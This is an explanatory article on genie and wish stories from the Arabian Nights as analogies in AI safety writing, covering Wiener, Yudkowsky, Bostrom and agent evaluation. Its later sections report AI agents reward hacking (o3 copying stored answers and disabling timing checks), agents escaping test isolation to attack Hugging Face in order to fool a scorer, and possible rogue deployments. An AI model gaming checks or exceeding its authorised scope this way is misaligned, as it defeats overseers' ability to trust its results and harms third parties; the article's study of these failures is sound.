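# The Thousand and One Nights in arguments about AI: genies, wishes and brass automata

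## The collection, its jinn and the wishes they grant

*The Thousand and One Nights* (in Arabic *Alf Layla wa-Layla*), which English readers usually call the *Arabian Nights*, is a collection of Arabic stories. Compilers kept changing it for about a thousand years, and it has no fixed text. Its jinn, or genies, are now a standard comparison for powerful machines, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who make the comparison have in mind a genie who lives in a lamp and grants three wishes, usually with a catch, but this picture only partly matches the jinn in the tales.

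In the story that frames the others, King Shahriyar is betrayed by his wife, and afterwards he marries a new bride each day and has her killed the next morning. Shahrazad (Scheherazade in most English retellings), his chief minister's daughter, marries him and breaks off a story at every dawn. He lets her live to hear the rest, and after a thousand and one nights he spares her for good.

### How the text grew

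The Nights began as a Persian book, now lost. Ibn al-Nadim, a bookseller in tenth-century Baghdad, knew it as *Hazar afsan*, "A Thousand Stories", and his summary already includes the murderous king and the bride who tells stories. He noted that the thousand nights held only about 200 tales, since most ran over several nights. Arabic writers of his time called the translation *Alf Layla*, "A Thousand Nights", and the extra night first appears in the title in the twelfth century.

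The oldest physical trace of the Nights is a piece of scrap paper. Reynolds (2008), in *A Thousand and One Nights*, a chapter on the history of the text, describes how Nabia Abbott of the Oriental Institute in Chicago came across it in 1948 and dated it to the early ninth century. Six people had written on the sheet, which carries a few lines of the Nights, the draft of a letter, a legal attestation and a drawing of a man.

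Few records of the book survive from between that scrap and the eighteenth century. The surviving Arabic manuscripts fall mostly into two groups, a Syrian one with 282 nights and an Egyptian one with 200, and compilers added, dropped and reworked tales as they copied. The book was not much admired. According to Reynolds, medieval authors who listed popular fiction, often to condemn it, never mention the Nights, though they repeatedly mention the voyages of Sindbad.

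The collection owes its fame to a French scholar, Antoine Galland. He had spent fifteen years buying manuscripts in the Ottoman Empire, but he learned of the Nights only after returning to France, and then sent to Syria for a copy. He began publishing a French translation in 1704. The book sold extremely well, and by the seventh volume he had used up his manuscript.

In March 1709, at the Paris lodgings of a fellow traveller, Galland met Hanna Diyab, a young Maronite Christian from Aleppo and a gifted storyteller. (Reynolds calls him a priest, but Diyab's memoir, first published in 2015, shows that he had briefly tried monastic life, given it up, and later sold cloth in Aleppo.) That spring Diyab told Galland more than a dozen tales, including "Aladdin" and "Ali Baba". Galland put them into his last volumes without mentioning Diyab and let readers believe that all the stories came from Arabic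 manuscripts. By Reynolds's count, nine of the twenty-one did.

No Arabic source earlier than Diyab contains "Aladdin" or its magic lamp. Diyab wrote the tale out in Arabic for Galland, but nobody has found those pages, so it is impossible to tell how much of the printed story is Diyab's and how much is Galland's. Some scholars now treat Diyab as its author. Two Arabic manuscripts of "Aladdin" later surfaced in Europe, but the editor Muhsin Mahdi showed that both were translations of Galland's French.

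Around 1775 a much larger version appeared in Egypt, with enough added stories to fill all 1,001 nights. Reynolds thinks European requests for a "complete" copy almost certainly contributed. Printers in Cairo and Calcutta used this Egyptian text in the 1830s and 1840s, and the explorer Richard Burton translated the Calcutta edition for private subscribers in 1885. His translation, *The Book of The Thousand Nights And A Night*, is in a mock-medieval English that is hard to read, but it keeps the indecent passages, including one wish story that is indecent throughout. He added "Aladdin" later, in the third volume of a sequel, *Supplemental Nights to the Book of the Thousand and One Nights*. He worked from one of the two Arabic manuscripts that Mahdi later discredited, which had itself been translated from French.

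### What a jinni is

*Jinn* is a plural; one of them is a *jinni*. Arabs believed in them before Islam, and the Qur'an treats them as real, a second people who live alongside humans but mostly out of sight. God made humans from clay and jinn from smokeless fire. Jinn can choose between good and evil, only some believe in God, and they will face judgement as humans will. They can change shape and do much that humans cannot, but they do not know the future. An *ifrit* is a powerful and often dangerous kind of jinni.

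The English word "genie" comes from the French *génie*, which derives from the Latin *genius*, the guardian spirit of a person or place. The French translation of the Nights used *génie* for *jinni* because the two words happened to sound alike and had roughly similar meanings, and English translators adopted it in the early eighteenth century. Because a guardian spirit exists to look after somebody, the borrowed word rather hides the fact that a jinni has a life of its own.

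That life is visible from the opening nights. In "The Merchant and the Jinni", which comes just before the fisherman's tale in Burton's version, a jinni has a claim on a merchant's life and intends to kill him. Three old men who happen to be passing each offer a story in exchange for a third of the merchant's blood. The jinni agrees, listens, shakes with pleasure and keeps the bargain.

The jinniyah, or female jinni, in the second old man's story loves him and saves his life, but she does not take orders from him. She appears on a beach in rags and asks him to marry her, which he does out of kindness. When his jealous brothers throw the couple into the sea, she changes shape, carries him to safety and explains that she is "a believer in Allah and in His Apostle". She says she will drown the brothers, and he begs her not to. "By Allah, there is no help for it but I slay them," she answers.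 His pleading seems to achieve, at most, that her sister turns them into dogs for ten years instead.

### The fisherman and the jinni

The tale of the fisherman and the jinni belongs to the old core of the collection, which the Syrian and Egyptian manuscripts share. A poor old fisherman casts his net exactly four times a day. One day his first three casts bring up a dead donkey, a pitcher full of sand and mud, and broken pots and glass. The fourth brings up a copper jar whose stopper carries the seal of Solomon, the biblical king who, in Islamic tradition, commanded the jinn.

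The fisherman prises the jar open, hoping to sell it. Smoke pours out and gathers into an ifrit, who is afraid at first because he thinks Solomon has come to kill him. The fisherman tells him that Solomon has been dead for eighteen hundred years. Relieved, the ifrit tells the fisherman to choose how he will die.

The jinni's explanation matters most for later uses of the story. Solomon had shut him in the jar for rebellion, and during his first hundred years on the sea bed he swore to make whoever freed him rich for life. When nobody came, he swore to give his rescuer the treasures of the earth, and later still to grant him three wishes. He was still not freed, so he lost his temper and swore to kill the man who let him out, allowing him to choose only how he would die. The fisherman faces death because he arrived too late, though he has done nothing wrong and worded nothing badly.

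The fisherman's pleading fails, so he tries a trick. He says he cannot believe that anyone so huge ever fitted into so small a jar. To prove that he did, the ifrit turns back into smoke and pours himself in. The fisherman claps the stopper on, and the ifrit begs to be let out.

The fisherman answers with a story about a king who executed the doctor who had cured him, and who died for it. The ifrit had been about to repay a kindness in the same way. But when the ifrit swears to do him no harm and to make him rich, the fisherman accepts the oath and opens the jar a second time. He then has no hold over the ifrit, but the ifrit keeps his oath. He leads the fisherman to a lake full of strangely coloured fish, tells him to take some to the sultan, and vanishes without granting a wish. The fish are the people of an enchanted city, the sultan sets out to investigate, and the fisherman's family ends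 up rich.

### Aladdin and the slave of the lamp

Aladdin is the idle son of a poor tailor in "one of the cities of China", though the characters behave as if they were in the Middle East. A sorcerer from North Africa, posing as his uncle, lends him a magic ring and sends him into a cave to fetch an old lamp. When Aladdin refuses to hand up the lamp, the sorcerer shuts him in. Aladdin rubs the ring by accident, and a jinni appears and lets him out. At home, his mother starts to clean the lamp, and a second, far stronger jinni appears and declares himself the slave of whoever holds it.

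There is no limit on what Aladdin may ask or how often. He asks for dinner, and later for jewels fit to send to a sultan. He has the jinni carry off the sultan's daughter and her new husband on their wedding night to wreck the marriage, and then marries her himself. When he orders a palace, he leaves much of the detail to the jinni, who finishes it by morning and makes it grander than the sultan's own. This jinni is very unlike the literal genie of modern jokes, who could have used the missing details for malicious compliance.

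The danger in "Aladdin" is that the jinni of the lamp obeys whoever holds it. The sorcerer gets the lamp by walking the streets offering new lamps for old, and the princess, who doesn't know what it is, makes the exchange. He tells the jinni to carry off the palace with the princess inside, and the jinni obeys at once, even though he has served Aladdin for a long time. Aladdin still has the ring, but its jinni is too weak to undo what the lamp's jinni did and can only take him to the palace's new location. There he and the princess kill the sorcerer and recover the lamp.

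The jinni of the lamp refuses only one order. The sorcerer's brother gets into the palace disguised as a holy woman and tells the princess that her great hall lacks only the egg of a roc (a giant bird of legend) to hang from the dome. She wants one, and Aladdin orders the jinni to fetch it. The jinni is furious. He shouts that Aladdin has told him to fetch the very being whom the slaves of the lamp serve and hang it up as an ornament, and that Aladdin and his wife deserve to burn with their palace for this. Then he calms down a little, grants that the idea was not Aladdin's own, and tells him who the visitor is. The jinni's obedience had looked total, but Aladdin discovers its limit by crossing it, and he survives because the jinni chooses to make allowances.

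Another jinni serves a ring in much the same way in "Ma'aruf the Cobbler", the last tale in Burton's ten volumes, and that ring also falls into the wrong hands.

### The man who saw the Night of Power

The Nights includes a very short, very rude story about three wishes that go wrong, but it has no jinni. The wishes are granted on the Night of Power, the night in Ramadan on which, Muslims believe, God first revealed the Qur'an. Burton tells the story in the sixth volume of his *Plain and Literal Translation of the Arabian Nights Entertainments*. It falls on the 596th night, far beyond the point where the old Syrian and Egyptian manuscripts stop.

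A man who has longed all his life to see the Night of Power sees the gates of heaven open and learns that God will grant him three prayers. He asks his wife what to pray for, and she suggests a larger penis. He prays, "O Allah, greaten my yard and magnify it," and it becomes as big as a column, so that he cannot sit, stand or move, and his wife runs away from him. They quarrel, and she tells him to pray for God to "make it less". He prays instead, "O Allah, rid me of this thing and deliver me therefrom", and it disappears altogether. He uses the last prayer to ask for it back as it was, and God restores it.

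A vizier tells the story to stop his king from executing a son on a woman's word, and his moral is that men should not listen to women. The story fits that moral badly. The wife chose the first wish, but the husband didn't specify a size, and the second disaster is entirely his fault because she had asked for less and he asked for none. The prayer that works asks for exactly a known state of affairs. Nothing suggests that God is tricking the man, who gets what he literally asks for without having thought about his wording.

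### How much of the modern genie is in the tales

The collection contains most elements of the familiar genie, but no single jinni has them all. The imprisonment comes from the fisherman's tale, and Solomon's captives reappear in the story of the City of Brass, sealed in brass vessels. The obedience comes from "Aladdin" and the ring stories. The slave of the lamp answers when somebody rubs it, but he is not serving a sentence inside it and never asks for his freedom, so the captive who must also obey seems to be a later blend of the two figures.

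Three wishes appear in a promise that the ifrit had already withdrawn, and in a story about God. Aladdin's wishes had no limit until twentieth-century retellings gave them one. The Night of Power comes closest to a wish granted to the letter, but its granter bears no malice. None of these tales has a spiteful genie who looks for loopholes. There may be one elsewhere in the Nights, since its editions together include more than 550 stories, but these are the stories closest to the popular figure.

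Writers on AI most often use the genie to warn about machines that carry out an instruction as worded and miss what the person wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew on the fisherman's tale to make this point. Writers now extend the warning to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Others use the sealed jar to illustrate the problem of containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "genie" as the name for one type of AI system. Some writers focus instead on the moving brass figures elsewhere in the Nights, which they describe as early robots.

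## The wish granted too literally

The comparison between a genie and a thinking machine is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was making it in the 1950s. He used the fisherman's tale to make two different points some years apart, but it supports only the earlier one.

### Wiener's two machines

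In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) warned general readers against letting machines make decisions on principles nobody had examined. In his 1954 revision, he divides decision-making machines into those that cannot learn and those that can. A machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded", and Wiener likens it to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. He considers a machine that learns more like the jinni in the bottle, since it makes its own decisions and nothing obliges it to make the ones we would have made.

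This fits the fisherman's tale well. Over centuries, the ifrit has reached a decision of his own, one the fisherman would never have made, and he doesn't misread anything the fisherman says. Wiener's advice that a djinnee found in a bottle "had better be left there" fits less well, because the fisherman opens the jar a second time and his family ends up rich.

Wiener worried that people would use machines to control other people, or would hand them decisions to escape responsibility. He did not expect the machines of his day to seize control themselves. He also thought an army or a corporation could be a machine with people for parts, and just as dangerous as one made of metal.

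Six years later, Wiener (1960) reversed his own classification of the fisherman's jinni. His *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, lists the tale with "The Monkey's Paw" and "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" among stories that assume "the agencies of magic are literal-minded". The other two fit that description, but the fisherman's tale does not, because the fisherman makes no wish.

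The article's argument holds even though its example is bad. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If an army trains a machine on war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while losing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Speed makes this worse, because the owners may not know when to switch the machine off until it is too late. Wiener wrote that they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". AI researchers now call this the specification problem, the difficulty of stating a goal so that achieving it as stated also achieves what the person intended.

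Wiener also wrote that masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he thought no slave could be completely both. The remark happens to fit "Aladdin", where the slave of the lamp seems to be both until Aladdin orders the roc's egg and the slave refuses.

### Samuel's reply

That September, *Science* published a reply from Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the checkers program that was Wiener's best evidence. After ten to twenty hours of practice, the program could beat Samuel, and Wiener took this to mean that Samuel no longer fully controlled it.

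Samuel disagreed, writing that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set, and it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed.

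Wiener's article had opened by rejecting almost exactly this view, and the machines built since then mostly support his position. The developers of a language model write a training procedure rather than instructions for how to proceed. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well, and the developers cannot simply read from those numbers what the model will do. Every step still follows from rules that people wrote, as Samuel could reply. He took this as a reason to expect that a machine's purposes would be its programmer's, but a procedure that people wrote can produce behaviour that none of them wanted. Such behaviour does not require magic, as Samuel said, and it may not require a will either.

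### The Outcome Pump

The modern form of Wiener's warning combines three claims:

- People never state everything they want, so many different results fit the words of a request.
- A system that searches hard enough for a high-scoring result will tend to find one that fits the words and misses the point.
- A system can understand what the person meant and still not act on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known illustration of how wording and search combine. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine. The user assigns each possible outcome a reset probability. When an outcome occurs, the Pump resets time with that probability and events run again. With the Pump running, the probability of an outcome *x* is proportional to *p(x)*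 × (1 − *r(x)*), where *p(x)* is its normal probability and *r(x)* is its reset probability. If heads has a reset probability of 99% and tails 1%, a fair coin will land tails 99 times in 100.

Now the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up her photograph to identify her and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, far from the centre of the building, so the reset probability is low.

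The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it is almost certain to be reset. The button doesn't help, because a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it, and a future in which he never presses it can stand. If he rules out explosions in advance, his mother falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the strength of the search. Suppose a firefighter would normally carry the mother to the pavement one time in ten, and an explosion would throw her across the street one time in 100,000. If the user sets mild reset probabilities, 50% for the pavement and 10% for the far side of the street, the firefighter remains over five thousand times likelier than the explosion. But if a future with her on the pavement has one chance in a billion of escaping a reset, and a future with her across the street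 has one in a thousand, the explosion becomes a hundred times likelier than the firefighter. Strengthening the Pump therefore shifts the likely result of the same wish from the ordinary rescue the user had in mind to freak events he never thought to exclude.

Each patch to the wish records one judgement that the user would have made on seeing the result, and Yudkowsky argues that there would always be more patches to add. The user also cares about his mother's health and state of mind, and he would rather the family dog didn't die fetching help, though he would accept its death to save her. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," Yudkowsky concludes. A genie would be safe only if it already shared the wisher's values, and then the wisher would hardly need to speak. This seems too strong for requests to a weak system, as the mild setting suggests, but it gets more plausible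 as the search gets stronger. The man in the Night of Power story could at least ask God to restore what he'd had before.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the post, saying that people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI had once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called this "obviously" false and pointed out that the example contains no AI. The example supports him, since the Pump has no mind and so cannot misunderstand anyone. The post is about how much information it takes to describe what people value. This matters for what developers must get an AI to *want*, but not for what an AI could work out for itself.

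### The genie that knows

Many people object that a superintelligence that kills everyone because somebody asked it for paperclips must have failed to grasp that the person didn't want to die. They argue that a machine that can't tell "make people happy" from "put everyone on a drip of pleasure drugs" is too stupid to be much of a threat, and that if it can tell the difference, its makers need only tell it to do what they mean.

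Rob Bensinger's 2013 answer, that the genie knows but doesn't care, has become a slogan. A system can have an accurate picture of what somebody wants without having goals that depend on it. A superintelligence might understand its makers' wishes better than they do and still pursue whatever goal they gave it.

Bensinger also answered the suggestion that we instruct a superintelligence to do what we mean. Its makers have to install that instruction early, in the much simpler program that will later grow into the superintelligence. That program doesn't yet understand the phrase "what we mean", so they have to define it in code. If they get the definition slightly wrong, the finished machine will see the mistake but have no reason to correct it. They can't ask it for help with the code, because by then it already has its goals.

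This part of the answer has aged less well because it assumes that programmers write an AI's goals by hand before the AI understands anything. With language models, the order is roughly the reverse. Training on huge amounts of text first gives the model a good grasp of what people mean, and developers then train it to be helpful and follow instructions. They can use an understanding that Bensinger's programmers would have had to write themselves. His distinction between knowing what people mean and caring about it still stands, but people can now test whether training reliably gives a model both.

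### What models do when they know

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure of a task in a way its designers did not intend. In an early and famous case, an AI playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* found a way to pile up points without racing properly. It had no concept of a boat race, so it could not have known that it was supposed to race.

Newer models can exploit the way a task is scored even when they can tell that the user wants something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of several models by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and focuses on OpenAI's o3. One task asked o3 to write a fast piece of code for a graphics chip. The scoring program compared the result with a correct answer it had already computed. o3's code found that stored answer and returned it, and also disabled the step that would have let the scorer measure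 the real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

That was unusual in o3's work as a whole. It hacked 0.7% of its runs on METR's largest set of tasks, though METR may have missed some hacks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks the rate was more than 43 times higher, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring program there. On one of those tasks it cheated in every run. It did not always admit that anything was wrong, and on some tasks it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

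METR also tried stating the intention in the prompt, adding one of several instructions to a single task and running each version twenty times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived, and that it may treat such tasks as puzzles in which any trick is allowed. Still, METR knows of only one human expert who cheated in a comparable way on its tasks, even though the experts could earn more money by scoring higher.

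The genie in jokes follows the words of a wish but violates its spirit. o3 violated both when it cheated after being explicitly told not to, so "too literal" describes its behavior poorly. It did still pursue a high score. METR's explanation is that training by trial and error strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating, and that the habit carries over to tests in which the model receives no reward. On this account, the model grants the wish its developers built into the training, and a user who later types a different wish may not be able to override it.

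The problem persisted into 2026. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two cases from a METR study that year. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use a particular piece of software and inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. An Anthropic agent cheated although its instructions prohibited cheating and workarounds. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a wider review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge.

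### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into practice software through one specified weakness and was told that any other method would fail. But the test was partly broken, and an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets could not be beaten that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

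METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked into why. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers the test asked for, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. It seemed to be the main motive for about 60, while roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts.

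As METR understands it, OpenAI never switched on the scoring check that the agents feared, and they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents recognized that the attack was not part of their job. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. One agent refused to take part. Others hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely changed what they did, and almost none considered telling a human. METR relied heavily on AI models to sort the material because there was too much to read by hand, so the counts are rough, but the quotations are stronger evidence. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior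 that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

### The Genie coefficient

The same month, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed measuring how far AI agents behave like genies, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. They start from the fact that every request leaves most of its meaning unsaid. They borrow an old joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. When they can't see any, they learn that it is in the cells of the eggplant. A friend you ask for coffee, by contrast, won't buy you a plantation, even though you never ruled it out.

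Their coefficient, whose name puns on the Gini coefficient for inequality, would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. It covers two kinds of failure:

| Name | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dionysus, after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch | The agent takes the request literally and delivers something the user never wanted | Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number |
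| Golem, after the clay guardian of Jewish legend | The agent delivers what the user wanted and tramples everything in the way | Asked to book a sold-out flight, it hacks the airline |

One botched task can show both. Ordinary errors, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, do not count, nor do cases where an outsider tricked the agent. None of the folk tales the essay retells comes from the Nights. Its genie, "bound to obey and indifferent to whether the wish was wise", is the modern figure, unlike the slave of the lamp, who must obey but is not indifferent.

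An agent fails if it does not do what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. This is a legal standard, and human judges would have to apply it. Schneier and Raghavan want the tests to run in sealed-off copies of real systems and to contain real temptations, including some jobs that no honest method can finish. Scores should reflect an agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. The testers should run the same model with more and less freedom to act, because the software that gives a model its tools also affects its behaviour. They should also check that the agent gets the job done, because otherwise a model could earn a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

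When Schneier and Raghavan published the design in July 2026, they had no finished benchmark or scores. They note that other researchers already test for some of what it would measure, such as reward hacking by coding agents, but that nothing combines these tests.

Readers of Schneier's blog found several weak points. The essay suggests that when an agent violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the AI has misbehaved, not the user. One reader replied that anyone who chooses an unreliable tool should be responsible for the result, like a builder who uses bad steel. An AI can't pay damages, so the proposal needs some person or company to be responsible, and the essay doesn't specify which. Another reader doubted that the sealed-off copies would stay sealed, given that OpenAI's agents had just got out of a test. A third expected models to recognise when they are being tested. A reader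 of a follow-up essay found it ironic to fix machines that chase scores by giving AI companies a new score to chase.

Schneier and Raghavan's follow-up, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, applies the idea to Hugging Face. It appeared four weeks before METR's findings and describes an AI that took its goal of a high score literally and went to steal the answers. This is right about the score but mostly wrong about the answers, since the agents cared more about the scorer. Schneier and Raghavan also argue that such behaviour is hard to guard against because "the instructions were fine" and the AI was trying to do what OpenAI had asked. But the instructions had ruled out other methods, and the agents understood that they were disobeying them.

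Schneier and Raghavan give two explanations of genie behaviour without separating them. They write that agents "won't have our conception of the box", which attributes the problem to a lack of context, and also that agents are indifferent to what we mean. METR's evidence shows indifference in several of the worst cases, although the tasks on which o3 defended its hacks suggest that ignorance is still sometimes the cause. A coefficient that scores only behaviour would not distinguish the two, even though they need different remedies. A fuller request or a chance to ask questions may help an agent that lacks context, but if the agent already knows what the user wants, its developers would have to change how they train it.

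## The genie as a type of AI system: Bostrom's oracle, genie and sovereign

Nick Bostrom used the genie to sort machines by the kind of job people would give them, whereas Wiener and Yudkowsky used magical wishes to warn about badly stated goals. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on controlling an AI far more capable than its makers, he describes several "castes" of system. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly to pursue very long-range aims. He contrasts these with tools, meaning software that isn't designed to pursue goals, such as a spreadsheet.

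Bostrom says in a note that the names are only labels and that readers should not take them seriously as analogies. Still, "genie" fits the slave of the lamp rather well, because he carries out an order and then does nothing until somebody gives him another. The fisherman's ifrit is not a genie in Bostrom's sense, because he takes no orders from the fisherman. The jinniyah who punishes her husband's brothers over his objections acts more like a sovereign.

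Bostrom's example of a weak genie is the world economy. He can pay to have a pizza delivered, but he can't use the economy to bring about peace on command, because it works like many small genies serving different masters.

### One request, three systems

Suppose people ask an oracle how to cure malaria. It returns text, perhaps a drug design and a plan for testing it. Nothing happens until somebody acts on the answer, so chemists can study the design and regulators can insist on trials.

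A genie given the command "cure malaria" makes the drug, tests it and distributes it itself, then stops. People can influence the work when they word the command, but after that they can intervene only where the designers have built in a pause.

A sovereign acts on a broad mandate from its makers, such as improving human health, and decides whether malaria comes first without needing a command. Its makers can be sure of being able to intervene only before they switch it on.

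Confinement, which Bostrom calls boxing, suits an oracle best because an oracle only has to give answers. To confine a genie, its makers would have to seal it in with its machinery and trust the walls to hold a superintelligence that has tools and building materials. Even if the walls held, Bostrom sees little gain in having the genie build something over asking an oracle for a blueprint. The genie would save people the construction work, but they would lose the chance to inspect the design first.

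The oracle's answer can still do harm. If the plan meets the request as worded but kills the patients, following it has the same result as asking a genie. An oracle might also use its answers to manipulate people. If its goal is to be accurate across every question it will ever receive, it has a reason to steer people towards easier ones. Bostrom suggests giving it the goal of answering a single question, after which it shuts down and starts afresh for the next. Developers could also run several oracles that cannot communicate and use only the answers they agree on. A question usually has many more possible false answers than true ones, so agreement would be some evidence of truth.

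Bostrom doubts that a very capable tool would remain only a tool. Researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator without a capacitor, normally an essential part, and the winning circuit used its own board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A far stronger search might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. He concludes that it may be better to build an agent deliberately, with its values stored separately from its beliefs so that people can inspect them. That was a reasonable hope in 2014, but nobody has built a language model with such a clean separation.

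### Butlers, previews and refusals

Bostrom thinks a sufficiently powerful genie that followed its commands literally might well kill everybody the first time it was used. He would prefer a "super-butler", which looks for a reasonable interpretation of a command and is motivated to act on it. He also describes a genie that predicts the main results of a command and asks for confirmation before it starts, and one that refuses any command whose predicted results meet a preset definition of disaster.

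The preview is less useful than it sounds. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that the genie must choose what to mention, because the future is large and a conversation is short. The genie can help if it knows that some feature of the plan might bother the user. But if it is wrong about the user's values and doesn't know how, it has no reason to mention the detail that matters.

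The slave of the lamp somewhat resembles a butler, but he refuses only one order, the request for a roc's egg, and he does so to protect the honour of the being he serves, not people the order might hurt. He never offers to preview the results of an order, and he might not be able to, because jinn don't know the future.

### Why the line between genie and sovereign is thin

A super-butler has to work out what its user really wants, which makes it hard to distinguish from a sovereign. Bostrom imagines a sovereign whose only goal is to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie. It would guess those commands, ask when unsure, and behave just like a genie. Conversely, a superintelligent genie could predict its next command, so he asks what anyone gains by making it wait for that command.

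Bostrom thinks that being able to tell a genie to stop is a largely illusory protection, because it works only when the failure is benign. If carrying out the current command has become a goal in itself, the genie will ignore an order to stop. Even a genie that had to obey new commands could prevent people from issuing them.

An oracle can stand in for a genie too, by giving step-by-step instructions. People could get a genie's code from an oracle that answers only "yes" or "no", by asking whether the first digit of the code is a zero, then the second, and so on. For Bostrom, then, the castes differ much more in the precautions they allow than in what people could eventually do with them.

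### Task-directed AGI

On Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment and mathematics, Yudkowsky gave Bostrom's genie a plainer name, task-directed AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds a condition that Bostrom's definition lacks, that each order can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. A machine told to make as much money as possible would start out as a genie by Bostrom's definition, but it might never finish and pause for its next order. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an AI that can "paint all cars pink" without going on to fill the future universe with pink cars.

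The hope is that people will find it easier to describe curing cancer without killing the patients than to describe everything they value. This slightly softens Yudkowsky's 2007 claim that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. Arbital describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Arbital's *Oracle* classifies the oracle as a subtype of genie. This is logical, since answering a question is a limited task, but it plays down the difference Bostrom cared about, which is how easily people can confine each one.

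In the comments on *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, took up Bostrom's question about waiting. Christiano proposed a "pseudo-genie" that usually predicts what a person would say when an ordinary genie would consult them, acts on that prediction, and only occasionally asks. He argued that it would cause a catastrophe only if it predicted badly or if the ordinary genie would have caused one anyway. He thought most bad predictions would be harmless, because it takes no subtle grasp of ethics to predict that users won't order their own deaths. A genie that had to ask about every longer-term decision, by contrast, would soon be impractical.

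Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He also worried that a powerful search for plans people would approve might find a fatal one that they approve by mistake. Language models have since become good at predicting ordinary human wishes, which supports Christiano's side. The reward hacking that METR found is a mild version of Yudkowsky's second worry, because in both cases the search finds whatever passes the check.

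Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has called Bostrom's distinction really useful and suggested that he and many others avoided it mainly because "genie" sounds unacademic. The common term now is "agent", which covers both systems that stop when the job is done and systems that keep going.

### The agents of 2026

Today's AI agents begin as genies, since they normally wait for a command, but they may then work for hours, choosing steps that nobody reviews. *Superintelligence 15* separates two things that Bostrom's castes combine, which are how far a system pursues goals and how much continuing say people have in what it does. An agent that fixes one line of code and reports back leaves people with plenty of say. The same agent would be closer to a sovereign if it were put in charge of a company's servers. Grace notes that even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

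A system's caste depends on its job and the surrounding software as much as on the model. One language model can be an oracle in a chat window and a genie once a company connects it to tools. Waiting for orders also gives little protection if the trouble comes during the job, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. More supervision would help, but Grace points out that it is slow, and closely supervised systems may lose out to more autonomous ones.

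### Scientist AI and the return of the oracle

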